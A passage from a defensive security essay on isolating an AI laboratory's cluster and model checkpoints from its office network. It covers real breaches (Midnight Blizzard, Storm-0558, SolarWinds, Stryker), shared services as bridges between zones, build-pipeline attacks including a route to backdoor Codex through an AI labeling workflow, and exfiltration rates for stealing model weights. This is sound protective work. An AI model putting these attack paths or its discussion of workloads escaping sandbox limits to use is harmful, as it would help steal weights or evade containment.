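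In that tenant, the attackers found an old test application with elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment. They created new applications and a user account to approve them in the corporate environment. They then used the old application to give the new ones a role that allows access to mailboxes, and targeted corporate email.

SpecterOps' *Microsoft Breach* (2024), a security company's reconstruction, explains how control of an application in one tenant can give access to another. When a second tenant approves an application, that tenant creates a local identity for it. Someone who controls the application in its home tenant can add a new credential there and use it to log in to the second tenant as that local identity. Andy Robbins, who helped create a tool for mapping such attack paths, told The Stack that a single permission could have let the old application give itself full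 control of the corporate tenant. Microsoft's account doesn't specify which permissions the application had.

The test tenant belonged in the top tier under the rule about control, because whoever controlled it could gain control of the corporate tenant. Microsoft had protected it as a test system instead. The laboratory could easily make the same mistake, for example with a trial deployment tool that still has permission to install software on the cluster.

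### A stolen signing key

In 2023, a Chinese group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read other people's email without stealing their passwords. It had a signing key, the secret that an identity system uses to sign the tokens that prove a user has logged in, so it could make tokens for any user it chose.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a US panel of government and industry experts, counts 22 organizations and more than 500 people among the victims. The intruders downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The department discovered the intrusion and told Microsoft.

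The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, because Microsoft has separate identity systems for consumers and organizations. But according to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), the developers of its mail system wrongly assumed that a software library checked which accounts a key was valid for, so the system accepted a consumer key for business email. To avoid the same error in a laboratory with two directories, jump servers and storage must check which directory issued a login, as well as whether the signature is genuine.

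Nobody outside the group knows how it got the key. In September 2023, Microsoft wrote that a crash in 2021 had left the key in a crash dump, a snapshot of a failed program's memory. It said staff then moved the dump from the isolated production network to the corporate network, where the group probably took it through an engineer's compromised account. In March 2024, Microsoft corrected this account, saying it had not found a crash dump containing the key. Its leading hypothesis is still that operational errors let the key leave the secure environment.

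The Cyber Safety Review Board criticized the delay because Microsoft had acknowledged the inaccuracy to the board in November 2023. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. Microsoft had stopped replacing its consumer signing keys in 2021, after a manual replacement was linked to a major outage, so a key from 2016 still worked in 2023. Based on practices it found across cloud providers, the board recommends replacing keys automatically, storing them in isolated systems and limiting what each one can sign for.

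The incident is good evidence that a signing key needs at least as much protection as the directory's administrators. It is much weaker evidence that moving files from production to the office is dangerous, because that part of the account is still a hypothesis.

### Privileged workstations

A privileged access workstation is a computer that administrators use only for administration. It has no email or general web browsing, so phishing messages can't reach it. Microsoft recommends requiring a second login factor, keeping the operating system up to date, physically securing the workstation and never administering it from a less trusted computer.

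A locked-down virtual desktop does not fully replace a locked-down device, because an attacker who has compromised the laptop used to reach the desktop can use the desktop too. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that the company moved higher-risk users to such desktops. Microsoft requires the device itself to be locked down for access to its production systems.

The laboratory should also build these machines itself. The review board describes how Storm-0558 got into Microsoft's corporate network in 2021. Microsoft believes the group had compromised an engineer's device at Affirmed Networks before Microsoft acquired the company in 2020. After the acquisition, Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials and let the device connect. The group captured a login token and used it to pose as the engineer.

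Workstations for 20 administrators would cost $60,000 at $3,000 each, which is trivial compared with the price of 8,192 GPUs. Administrators will probably mind the inconvenience more, because they have to switch computers to read a colleague's message about the fault they are fixing.

### Help desks, device management and stray secrets

A laboratory can set up separate accounts and devices correctly and then give the office control of them through a support process.

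An office help desk that can reset a cluster administrator's password can take control of the cluster. In its review of Lapsus$ and related criminal groups, the Cyber Safety Review Board (2023) found that attackers researched the answers to employees' security questions, then phoned support desks and persuaded staff to reset credentials. The laboratory should have cluster administrators reset each other's passwords in person.

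Device-management tools install software on a company's computers, change their settings and can erase them remotely. In March 2026, attackers used such a tool against Stryker, a medical technology company. ThaiCERT's *Stryker Hit by Cyberattack via Microsoft Systems* cites a preliminary analysis indicating that the attackers took over administrator accounts, created new ones with full privileges and used Microsoft's Intune to wipe many devices. TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack* reports a similar assessment from Cisco's researchers, who thought the attackers had probably reached the Intune console.

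A thief would use the same kind of tool to install spying software instead. If the office's tool also managed the cluster administrators' workstations, an attacker could use it to get from the office to the cluster without having to breach the firewall. AABB's *CISA Urges Stronger Endpoint Security Controls Following Cyberattack on Stryker* (2026) reports that CISA recommends requiring a second administrator to approve high-impact actions. That would stop an attacker with one stolen account, but perhaps not an attacker who can create a second administrator account and use it to approve the action. Managing the privileged workstations with a separate tool, run from inside the cluster's administration zone, avoids giving attackers this route from the office to the cluster.

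Secrets can also end up on the corporate network, for example when an engineer saves a script containing a cluster password on a shared drive, where everyone with access can read it. Scanning for passwords helps, but Microsoft acknowledged limitations in its own scanning technology in its correction on Storm-0558. Credentials that expire within hours are safer because a forgotten copy soon becomes useless.

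Uber's breach in September 2022 is often cited as an example of this mistake. Press reports at the time described an administrator's password in a script on a shared drive, but Uber's *Security update* (2022) doesn't mention one. According to Uber, the attacker probably bought a contractor's password after malware had infected the contractor's personal device. Each of the attacker's login attempts sent the contractor a request for approval, and the contractor eventually accepted one.

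The attacker then accessed several other employees' accounts and gained elevated permissions in tools including Google's office suite and Slack. They downloaded some Slack messages and information from a finance tool, and posted a message to the whole company. Uber, which was still investigating, had seen no sign that they accessed the production systems behind its apps. This is consistent with a working boundary between office and production, but Uber didn't explain what had kept the attacker out. The attacker also revealed the intrusion early, which a spy would not do.

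### Microsoft's repairs in figures

Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security program, in November 2023. Its reports contain the most detailed public figures on how hard it is to separate identities in a large company.

Microsoft's July progress report, *Securing our future* (2026), says that phishing-resistant login methods now protect 99.97% of user and device pairs. The company has removed 1.4 million unused applications and isolated 98.7% of the credentials it tracks across boundaries, such as those between tenants, up from about 94% in April 2025.

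In a company with 100,000 such credentials, the remaining 1.3% would be 1,300 that might still offer a way across, and Midnight Blizzard needed only one application. Microsoft's summary doesn't give the total number of credentials.

Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) says that three of the program's objectives have reached their target, three are nearly complete and twelve have made significant progress. The company listed 29 objectives in November 2025, so if the list hasn't changed, 11 are in none of those groups more than two and a half years after the program began.

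### The cost of a second directory

People usually object that a second directory doubles the work and leaves orphaned accounts, which still function after their owners have left. For example, someone may close a departing researcher's office account but forget the one on the cluster. Microsoft's experience supports the objection. It stopped recommending the administrative forest to most organizations partly because of the cost, and Midnight Blizzard got into Microsoft's systems through a neglected test tenant. Microsoft had removed 6.3 million tenants by April 2025, and it retired another 560,000 unused or aged ones by November.

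The work doesn't have to double, because most employees don't need a second account. Suppose the laboratory has 400 staff, of whom 50 work directly with the main model (the most that RAND suggests for SL3) and another 20 administer the cluster. It would manage 70 extra accounts, or about 18% more. But the second directory needs its own servers, backups and updates, and at least two people who know how to repair it, however few accounts it holds.

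To catch orphaned accounts, the personnel system could send the cluster a daily list of people who have left. The cluster should let this list disable accounts but never create or reactivate them, so an attacker on the office network can't use it to get in. The attacker could still use it to lock everyone out, so the cluster should ask a person to confirm if the list suddenly names more than a few people, and should ignore any emergency accounts on it. Accounts could also expire every 30 days unless a manager renews them, in case the list fails. If the cluster accepts each account only from its owner's workstation, a former employee who has returned that workstation would have trouble using an orphaned account.

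Software accounts are harder to clean up than staff accounts, because no personnel system lists them or records when they are no longer needed. The laboratory should give each one a named owner and an expiry date. If the owner leaves and nobody takes over the account within a month, the laboratory should disable it, even though this will occasionally break a forgotten job.

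## Shared services that connect zones

The laboratory's table of conduits left out several services that both the office and the cluster need: monitoring, log collection, software builds and installation, backups, and scanning for known flaws. Companies often buy one product for each job and use it in every zone, so a single server in the office may have powerful accounts in all of them. An attacker on the researcher's laptop can't connect to the management zone directly, but may well be able to reach that server.

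### What makes a service a bridge

A service is a bridge between two zones if it exchanges traffic with machines in both and has authority in at least one. Having authority in a zone means that machines there follow the service's commands, run software it supplies or let it read their files. Bridges with authority in the cluster are the useful ones for an attacker who starts in the office.

A conduit is a single approved path, and a bridge can join two conduits that the laboratory approved separately. Suppose staff open the monitoring server's web page from their laptops, and the monitoring server logs in to every GPU server to check on it. Both connections are justified, and the firewall enforces the rules for both correctly. An attacker who takes over the monitoring server from a laptop can still use it to reach the GPU servers. Anyone who reviews conduits one at a time will miss this route,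 so the laboratory also has to compute the routes that conduits form together.

A service can have authority over a machine without having an account on it. A package mirror, which keeps local copies of software, never logs in to a GPU server, but the server runs what it downloads from the mirror. Even a clock server has a little authority, because an attacker who sets the cluster's clocks back may make an expired credential work again. The building zone sends coolant readings to the copy that NCSC recommends for office viewers but accepts nothing back, so that copy is not a bridge.

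The table shows how companies commonly set up seven of these services. Data-transfer nodes are bridges too.

| Service | Who opens the connection | Rights in the cluster | What an attacker in the office could do with it | Safer form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The monitoring server | Often an administrator's account on each machine | Run commands on every machine it monitors | Readings flow one way, out of the cluster |
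| Log collection | A program on each machine | That program often runs as root | Read secrets in logs, delete evidence | The cluster keeps its own logs and sends copies out |
| Build pipeline | The build worker, asking for jobs | Credentials for publishing software | Add code to software the cluster installs | Staff discard each worker after one build |
| Deployment and configuration | The deployment server | Root on each machine | Install anything anywhere | Machines pull signed releases |
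| Package mirror | The machine that wants a package | None, but machines run what it supplies | Replace a package | The cluster has its own read-only mirror |
| Backup | The backup server or a program on each machine | Read and overwrite every file | Copy a checkpoint, restore altered files | The cluster has its own backup system |
| Vulnerability scanner | The scanner | Often an administrator's account on each machine | Use the scanner's logins | Each machine reports its own software versions |

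### Monitoring and logs

The best-known attack through monitoring software became public in December 2020 and involved Orion, a SolarWinds product that organizations use to monitor and manage their networks. SolarWinds (2021) said that an attack on its systems had inserted a vulnerability named SUNBURST into several versions of Orion. APMdigest's *SolarWinds Orion Hacked at Multiple Government Agencies* quotes FireEye, a security company that was also a target, as saying that tampered updates gave the attackers access to organizations around the world, possibly from spring 2020.

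CISA ordered US civilian agencies to disconnect the affected Orion machines. According to CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise*, the flaw gave attackers access to systems that manage network traffic, and disconnecting was the only known remedy at the time. *Emergency Directive 21-01* also told agencies with the necessary skills to copy the machines' memory first, look for new accounts and search stored traffic for unfamiliar outside addresses. Agencies had to wait for further guidance before reinstalling Orion, even a patched version, so they were without this monitoring tool while they looked for an intruder.

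The SolarWinds attackers got in through a supplier, while an attacker on an office laptop would have to break into the monitoring server from the office network, but once inside, both would be in much the same position. Orion may not have been the SolarWinds attackers' only way in, because CISA was also investigating similar intrusions at organizations where it had found no affected copy of the software.

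The laboratory can avoid giving a monitoring server this much power by making telemetry (machine readings such as temperatures and error counts) flow only out of the cluster. Each server would send its readings to a collector inside the cluster, which would forward a copy to the office. The office server would need no account in the cluster, and the firewall would reject any connection from it to the cluster.

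An ordinary network connection still carries replies, so a compromised office server could answer the collector with malformed data. A data diode prevents this because it sends light down a fiber to a receiver and has no hardware for sending anything back. The receiver can't confirm what arrived, so the sender has to repeat messages or add redundant data, and some readings will still go missing. The cluster should keep a full copy of the readings for investigations.

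An attacker can also use a one-way telemetry link to send out stolen data. If 1,024 servers each send 200 readings of 8 bytes every ten seconds, the link carries about 1.3 megabits per second. An attacker who replaced the readings with pieces of the model could send out the 71-gigabyte copy in about five days, the same time as through a virtual desktop's screen. The office probably doesn't need that much detail. If the collector averaged the readings over each unit of 72 servers and sent the averages once a minute, the link would carry 3.2 kilobits per second, and the same theft would take more than five years. This protection works only if the attacker doesn't control the collector, so the collector shouldn't run on a GPU server.

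Logs are harder to shrink, because investigators need individual events. They also contain usernames, commands and sometimes a password that someone typed in the wrong place, so the cluster should filter them before sending copies to the office. The program that collects the logs should get its settings from the management zone. If it runs as root and takes its settings from an office server, an attacker on that server might configure it to collect other files, such as Slurm's shared key.

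### Build pipelines

A build pipeline turns source code into software that machines can install. When someone proposes a change, the build server sends it to a build worker, which GitHub calls a runner. The worker tests the change by running it, often before anyone has reviewed it. An attacker using the researcher's account can run code on a worker just by proposing a change. *Defending Continuous Integration Continuous Delivery* (2023), from WA SOC, a government security center in Western Australia, lists this kind of attack as "poisoned pipeline execution".

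Organizations can rent workers from GitHub or run their own, known as self-hosted runners. An AI laboratory has a good reason to run its own, since testing some of its code requires GPUs. Elastic's *Detecting CI/CD pipeline abuse with LLM-augmented analysis* notes that self-hosted runners often have access to internal networks. The runner opens the connection to the build server, so an attacker's job can get past a firewall the same way an editor tunnel does.

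In January 2024, security researchers disclosed that they could have tampered with PyTorch, the open-source framework from Meta that many AI developers use to train models. The researchers first submitted a typo correction. Once PyTorch had accepted it, GitHub treated them as contributors and ran their later proposals without requiring approval (Willison, 2024). SecurityWeek's *New Class of CI/CD Attacks Could Have Led to PyTorch Supply Chain* explains that a self-hosted runner installed with the default steps keeps running from one job to the next. A program left behind by one job can then interfere with later jobs. The possible results included stolen secrets and malicious PyTorch releases, according to Techzine's *Critical supply chain attack possible via PyTorch*.

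The researchers suggested requiring approval for every outside collaborator. That is sensible for a public project, but it wouldn't stop the attacker in the laboratory, who is using an employee's account. Discarding the worker after each job helps in both cases, because nothing an attacker leaves on it survives to the next build.

A fresh worker inherits any malicious code in the disk image it starts from. In *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All*, Khan (2023) describes finding a similar weakness in the project where GitHub prepares images for the workers it hosts. The weakness lasted from February to July 2023, and Khan thought an attacker could very probably have inserted malicious code into all of those images. GitHub paid a $20,000 reward for the report. The laboratory should build its worker images in a separate pipeline that ordinary researchers can't change.

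GitHub has been trying to make these attacks harder. *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026) described changes in July to its build service, GitHub Actions, and to npm, a large public collection of JavaScript packages. The changes did not end the attacks. *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* (Poireault, 2026) reported in November that researchers had found a malicious build workflow in tens of thousands of code repositories, including some of Uber's. According to StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom*, the attackers used compromised accounts to make harmless-looking proposals and then add a script to the main version of the code. GitHub Actions ran the script, which stole secrets, and the attackers quickly reversed the change to hide it.

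AI laboratories' own pipelines have had weaknesses too. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) describes a route toward tampering with the package for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The route started at a workflow that used an AI model to label bug reports, which few people would think of as a way into a software release.

Thoughtworks' *Zero trust security for CI/CD* (2023) recommends short-lived build workers, accounts with minimal rights, and temporary logins in place of stored secrets. The laboratory should also keep the credentials for publishing software on a machine that never runs proposed code. Tests that need GPUs could run on a few servers with no checkpoints attached. If each build needs a new worker that takes two minutes to start, 500 builds a day would add about 17 hours of machine time. Researchers wouldn't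 notice the delay if a few spare workers were always ready.

### Push and pull deployment

A deployment tool installs software on many machines, and a configuration tool keeps their settings consistent. In a push design, a central server connects to each machine as root and makes the changes. In a pull design, each machine regularly connects to a store of releases, then downloads and installs the latest one.

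When the machines pull releases from the store, the office server no longer needs an account in the cluster or a firewall rule to let it in. But whoever can put a release in the store still decides what the machines run. To move that decision out of the office, the laboratory needs signed releases. Someone in the administration zone would approve each release and sign it with a key that never leaves that zone, and every machine would refuse a release without a valid signature. An attacker who took over the store could then delete releases but couldn't create one that the machines would accept.

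An attacker could also offer an old release that has a valid signature and a known flaw. Machines should refuse to install a version older than the one they have, unless an administrator signs an exception. The attacker might hide new releases too, so the store's signed list of current versions should expire after a day or two. A machine that can't get a fresh list would raise an alarm.

A release with a valid signature can still be unsafe. The tampered Orion updates came from SolarWinds itself, so checking their origin didn't protect customers. *Ship fast, but guard faster* (Schneider, 2026) recommends isolating the build environment as well as signing its output. For its most sensitive software, the laboratory could also build each release twice, on separate systems with different administrators, and sign it only if the results match exactly. This takes considerable work because ordinary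 builds differ in small details such as timestamps.

Pulling is slower than pushing in an emergency. If each server checks for releases every 30 minutes, an urgent fix takes 15 minutes on average to arrive. The laboratory only has to block pushes from the office, so it can still push from inside the cluster, where Base Command Manager already controls the GPU servers.

An attack in November 2026 showed how quickly a push tool can spread malware. *Rogue remote-access campaign spread through ScreenConnect add-on, researchers say* (Otto, 2026) reports that an intruder used ScreenConnect, a remote management product from ConnectWise, to install rogue copies of the software on at least 288 computers in 48 organizations. About a third of the installations happened in the first ten minutes and the rest within about 90. The security company Huntress traced the activity to an add-on that bypassed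 ScreenConnect's user accounts and second login factor and checked only a shared key, which was blank by default in two versions of the add-on.

Huntress found that most copies of the add-on were legitimate, but that customers had usually installed them for a project and not removed them afterwards. ConnectWise found no evidence of a flaw in ScreenConnect itself and was still investigating how the intruder first got in. A laboratory that reviewed the management product but not its add-ons could easily have missed this connection between zones.

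The attackers who wiped Stryker's devices through its management tool in March 2026 may not have needed malware. AHA's *CISA urges organizations to harden endpoint management systems following Stryker cyberattack* reports that Stryker found no sign of it. Software that looks for malicious programs is a weak defense when the harmful command comes from a tool the company installed. Besides a second administrator's approval, CISA (2026) recommends limiting what each role can do and which devices it can act on. In the laboratory, no role in the office's management tool should cover machines in the cluster.

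### Package mirrors

Training jobs depend on many third-party software packages. The laboratory can keep copies on a mirror so that GPU servers don't need internet access to install them. If the office and the cluster share one mirror and researchers can upload packages to it, an attacker who controls a researcher's laptop can upload an altered version of a common package, and a training job can later install it, without either step breaking a firewall rule.

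The safer design uses two mirrors. The outer one downloads packages from the internet and has no connection to the cluster's machines. Staff test packages there and copy the ones they approve to the inner mirror, which has no internet connection and which the cluster can read but not change. In this design, each project also keeps a list of its packages and their cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the files. The installer refuses a package whose hash doesn't match, so an attacker would have to change the list as well as the mirror.

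This protects the laboratory against later tampering but not against a package that was malicious when staff approved it. The same danger exists on laptops. Researchers will also complain when a package they need is missing. Admitting popular packages automatically after a week's delay, as with editor extensions, would handle most requests, and staff could review the rest by hand.

### Backup and vulnerability scanners

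A backup system must read files to copy them and write files to restore them, so its credential is among the most powerful in any organization. In October 2026, attackers obtained a credential for ConnectWise's cloud backup service and used it to enter customers' Microsoft 365 systems. Justin Kohler of SpecterOps said a second login factor didn't apply because an application was logging in, not a person (Palmer, 2026, *ConnectWise Shuts Off Cloud Services*). In at least one organization, the attackers gave themselves the highest administrator role.

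IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026) gives Huntress's count of affected customers as of October 16. ConnectWise stored the credential in its systems, so a customer could have followed every rule for protecting passwords and still been exposed. The logins came from a hosting company's address that the backup service didn't normally use, so a rule that accepted the credential only from the usual addresses would probably have blocked them.

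ConnectWise had no evidence that anyone had compromised the backup data itself, according to *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service as hacker targets Microsoft 365 users* (Jones, 2026). Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the attack to a group it calls Storm-0940, which used AI agents to work faster. Otto describes the group as aligned with the Chinese state.

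If the laboratory's office backup system also covered the checkpoint store, an attacker who controlled that system could copy the model without accessing a GPU server. The cluster should have its own backup system, and the account that makes nightly copies should be able to read files but not restore them. An administrator could enable a separate restore account for an hour when needed. The storage zone could also encrypt files before the backup system receives them, so a stolen backup would be useless without the key.

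Vulnerability scanners look for outdated software and unsafe settings. For a thorough scan, they log in to each machine, often as an administrator, and companies tend to let them through every internal firewall. Google Cloud's *Proactive Defense* (2026) warns that attackers target security scanners because these tools have elevated rights in build pipelines. Elastic describes the compromise of the code repository for Trivy, a scanner from Aqua, which exposed 33,000 secrets across nearly 7,000 machines. The attackers used stolen tokens that were still valid weeks after the theft.

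The laboratory doesn't need a scanner that logs in to machines for most checks. Each machine can send out a list of its installed software with its other telemetry, and a server elsewhere can compare the list with a database of known flaws. The list needs protection because it would help an attacker choose which flaw to use, but it doesn't let anyone run a command. Checking which ports are open does require a scanner on the network, but that scanner can stay inside the cluster and work without passwords.

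### OpenAI's network changes

After an incident on its research network in July 2026, OpenAI reported that blocking direct internet access was not enough when workloads could reach shared services that had onward paths. It has since been restricting outbound traffic from its research clusters to a short list of approved destinations. The restrictions also cover indirect routes through shared services, cloud infrastructure and private network links.

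High-risk workloads may not have any direct or indirect internet access except through one service that supplies cached copies of internet content for specific tasks. That service still connects the workloads to the internet, but one connection is much easier to protect than a dozen. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that these workloads can reach.

OpenAI also puts high-risk workloads behind two independent layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. Gateways and separate firewalls enforce the limits, and further controls are meant to stop a workload or a compromised service from changing its own limits or opening a new route out. For the laboratory, that means enforcing the limits with switches or network cards that the GPU servers can't administer.

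The two layers would not be independent if the same configuration tool wrote the rules for both. OpenAI describes much of this as work in progress, so it is too early to judge how well the new boundaries work.

### The cost of separate instances

Running a separate copy of each service in every zone costs money and staff time. Seven services in each of nine zones would make 63 instances, 56 more than if the zones shared one copy of each. If each instance takes a day of maintenance a month, the extra 56 would occupy almost three full-time engineers, and some instances would probably go without updates. A neglected server with root access to its zone could be worse than a well-maintained shared one.

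The laboratory doesn't need that many. One set for the office and one for the cluster would add seven instances, or about a third of one engineer's time. Even that may be too much for a very small laboratory, which should start with deployment, backup and the package mirror, because these services can run code or read checkpoints. It can leave monitoring until later if the readings already flow one way.

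The more serious objection to separate systems is that each group of defenders sees only part of an attack. Suppose an attacker steals a session on a researcher's laptop, logs in to the cluster and submits a job that reads an unusual number of files. The office's security staff see an odd program on a laptop, and the cluster's administrators see a researcher running a job. Both groups may fail to act until someone connects the two observations.

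Defenders need every zone's data in one place, which they can have without a system that can command every zone. Each zone can keep its own tools and send copies of its records to a central store. OpenAI is setting up a common monitoring baseline for its research environments, covering accounts, networks and control planes. The laboratory could likewise have every zone record the same events in the same format. The store would need its own zone, because an attacker who read it could learn a great deal about the cluster.

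Sharing one monitoring system across zones can also blind defenders. When CISA told agencies to disconnect Orion, an agency that used it everywhere lost the view Orion gave of its whole network at once. If the agency had used separate systems from different suppliers, it would have kept part of that view.

Separate systems slow the response to an attack. An analyst in the office who sees an attack in the central store can't disconnect a GPU server and has to call someone who can. The ScreenConnect intruder reached roughly 96 computers in ten minutes, so a phone call at night might come too late. The laboratory could add a conduit that accepts only requests to disconnect a named server from the network. An attacker in the office could use it to interrupt training, so the cluster should require a second person's approval after the first few servers, even though a fast attack might then spread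 before staff can contain it.

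## Zones built from cloud accounts and virtual networks

If the laboratory rented its servers from a cloud provider, it would have no switches to configure. It would define its zones in the provider's settings, using network paths to control which machines can exchange traffic and permission policies to control what each user or program may do to each file, server or setting.

An attacker who gets past either the account boundary or the network boundary can use that access to get past the other. For example, an attacker with permission to edit firewall rules can open a closed network path. Similarly, if an attacker reaches a server over the network and runs code on it, they can usually act with whatever permissions the laboratory gave that server.

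### A bucket with no route from the office

If the laboratory puts its GPU servers on a private network with no route from the office, the attacker on the researcher's laptop can't connect to them. But if the laboratory saves its checkpoints to a bucket, they are held outside that network, in a storage service that the provider runs for all its customers. That service normally accepts requests at a public internet address. It checks who signed a request and whether that user or program may read the file. Unless a policy also restricts where requests can come from, the same token gives access to the bucket from a GPU server, an office or a hotel.

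An attacker who copies such a token can download the model to their own computer despite the missing route. Tokens usually expire within hours, but some credentials last much longer. Microsoft (2025) warns that an attacker who finds a storage account key in source code or a configuration file, even an old version, may be able to go straight to stealing data.

### Accounts and networks at three providers

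In AWS (Amazon's cloud), the basic container for servers, storage and the permissions on them is called an account, which is different from a person's login. The equivalent is a subscription in Microsoft's Azure and a project in Google Cloud.

A virtual network is a private range of addresses with routes and firewall rules that the cloud provider's software enforces. Peering joins two virtual networks so that their machines can reach each other at their private addresses. A private endpoint gives one of the provider's services, such as storage, an address inside the customer's virtual network. An organization-wide policy sets limits that the administrators of individual accounts can't lift.

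| | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container for resources | Account | Subscription | Project |
| Group of containers | Organizational unit | Management group | Folder |
| Top of the organization | Organization, run from a management account | Entra tenant | Organization |
| Virtual network | VPC | Virtual network | VPC network |
| Link between two networks | VPC peering | Virtual network peering | VPC Network Peering |
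| Private route to the provider's services | VPC endpoint | Private endpoint | Private Google Access, Private Service Connect |
| Organization-wide policy | Service and resource control policies | Azure Policy | Organization Policy |
| Perimeter around services | Data perimeter, built from policies | Network security perimeter | VPC Service Controls |

AWS accounts and Azure subscriptions are only roughly equivalent. Each AWS account has its own roles and can have its own users. Azure subscriptions belong to an Entra tenant, as Microsoft explains, so splitting a cluster into five subscriptions separates its resources but leaves all users in one directory.

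Peering isn't transitive, so if the office network peers with a tools network, and the tools network peers with the training network, the provider won't route traffic from the office to training. An attacker could still take over a machine in the tools network and use it as a relay.

According to Microsoft's *What is Azure Private Link?*, customers who use a private endpoint no longer need to expose the service to the public internet. But creating the endpoint doesn't close the service's public address, so the laboratory has to close it separately.

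### Tying permissions to network origin

To keep attackers with stolen tokens out of the bucket, the laboratory needs a rule that checks where a request comes from as well as who sent it.

Google's VPC Service Controls let a customer draw a perimeter around a group of projects. Google Cloud explains that services inside can communicate freely, while requests across the perimeter fail unless an ingress or egress rule allows them. The perimeter works independently of ordinary permissions, so a valid token doesn't work from an unapproved network, and a bucket that someone has made public by mistake stays closed to outsiders. The perimeter also blocks copying from a bucket inside it to one outside, so a thief can't use the cloud's own copy command to move a checkpoint into their own project.

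The perimeter covers only the Google services that support it, and it doesn't block traffic to other companies' servers. A GPU server inside could still upload a checkpoint to an outside website, so the laboratory also has to restrict outgoing traffic in the virtual network. Google's "perimeter bridge" joins two perimeters but gives the projects on both sides equal access to each other, so an ingress rule for one role is much safer.

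AWS customers build a data perimeter from general-purpose policies. AWS's *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters* defines the goal as letting only trusted identities reach trusted resources from expected networks. Service control policies limit what the organization's users and roles can do, resource control policies limit how anyone can use its resources, and endpoint policies limit what passes through a private endpoint. Service control and resource control policies only limit permissions, so a user still needs a separate policy that grants access.

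How well this protects against an attack from an office laptop depends on which networks the laboratory allows. A sample AWS policy blocks storage requests unless they come from the company's office addresses, a private endpoint anywhere in its organization, or AWS's own services. The table compares this policy with two alternatives, assuming the attacker has a valid token that can read checkpoints.

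| Where the request comes from | Permissions only | AWS's sample policy | Only the training account's endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's own computer | Opens | Denied | Denied |
| Laptop on the office network | Opens | Opens | Denied |
| Server in the office's cloud account, through its private endpoint | Opens | Opens | Denied |
| Job in the training account | Opens | Opens | Opens |

AWS's sample suits a company whose staff open files from their desks, and AWS tells customers to adapt it. For checkpoints, the laboratory should remove the office addresses and name the one endpoint it trusts. No network rule can address the case in the last row, because a malicious job runs in the same place as a legitimate one.

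Some AWS services, such as bucket replication, work from Amazon's own network, so a fuller version of the sample exempts any role with a certain tag. Anyone who can add that tag to a role can remove it from the perimeter, and AWS advises customers to protect such tags from unauthorized changes.

AWS also shows how to apply network restrictions to identities instead of buckets. It recommends this only for the riskiest identities, which the customer marks with another tag, because AWS services often use customers' roles from Amazon's network. An identity that someone forgets to tag has no network restriction, so a rule on the checkpoint bucket is more reliable because it applies to every identity by default.

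Azure's equivalent, the network security perimeter, is newer. *Protect your Storage accounts using network security perimeter* (TJ, 2025) announced in September 2025 that it was generally available for storage accounts. It closes public access by default, and in enforced mode its rules override the storage account's own firewall. But Microsoft notes that it doesn't affect traffic through private endpoints, so the laboratory has to control who can create and approve them.

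An error in any of these policies could stop training by cutting off the servers from their own checkpoints. Google's dry-run mode records the requests that a perimeter would block, but doesn't block them. The laboratory could keep this mode on for at least one full cycle in which a training job saves a checkpoint, crashes and resumes, before enforcing the perimeter.

### The laboratory in five accounts

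A cloud deployment can put NIST's four supercomputing zones in a single virtual network. AWS publishes templates that do this, with separate subnets and firewall rules for each zone. The design controls traffic between the zones, but if they share one account, a single administrator role can cover all of them.

Separate accounts add a permission boundary. An administrator of the training account has no power over the checkpoint account unless someone grants it. The laboratory could use five accounts, for training, checkpoints, security logs, shared tools and office systems, with these links:

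| From | To | Network path | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Training | Login gateway only | Submit jobs as a researcher |
| Office | Shared tools | Code server only | Propose code |
| Training | Shared tools | Private endpoint | Read signed releases |
| Training | Checkpoints | Private endpoint | Read and add one project's checkpoints |
| Each of the other four | Security logs | Provider's log delivery | Add records |

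These are eight of the 20 possible directed links among five accounts. None uses peering, which would join whole networks and require firewall rules to restrict the connection.

The checkpoint account holds a bucket and no servers, so an attacker has no machine to log in to there. Training jobs can add checkpoints but can't delete them or change the bucket's policy. An intruder who takes over the training account also can't erase the records of what they did there, because those are in the log account.

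The office network can still reach the checkpoints indirectly, through a training job. The bucket's policy can distinguish between roles but not between the people whose jobs use them. Experiments therefore need a different role from the main run, or every researcher's job can read the main model.

### Who can undo the design

The organization administrator can change organization-wide policies and can usually gain access to any account. *Your Microsoft Cloud Is the Attackers Computer* (Metcalf, 2025) describes Entra's top role, Global Administrator, as having "1-click full control of all Azure subscriptions".

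Microsoft (2025) documents an attack that used this power. A ransomware group called Storm-0501 broke into a large company whose subsidiaries kept separate Azure tenants. After gaining control of one subsidiary's office directory, the group tried to log in to that subsidiary's tenant as several privileged users, but access policies and second login factors stopped it. It then moved through the trust relationships between the subsidiaries' directories to a server that synchronized accounts with another tenant.

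In that tenant, the group found a Global Administrator account that belonged to no person and had no second factor. It reset the account's password in the office directory, and the synchronization service copied the new password to the cloud. The group then registered its own second factor and tried one company machine after another until it found one that met the tenant's device rule.

A single operation gave the group the power to assign roles in every subscription, and the group used that power to make itself owner of all of them. It opened closed storage accounts to the internet, stole the data and deleted backups. Resource locks and immutability policies, which stop people from deleting or altering files, blocked some of the deletions, but the group removed several of these protections.

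Separate tenants are a stronger boundary than the laboratory's five accounts, but in this case they failed because the passwords came from office directories. Microsoft advises customers to give Global Administrators cloud accounts with no ties to the office directory. The laboratory should go further and move its office systems into a separate organization. The cluster's organization would have two or three administrators with separate identities and devices, who would use their top role only for rare changes. The laboratory should also send a copy of the logs outside the cluster's organization, because an administrator there could tamper with the log account.

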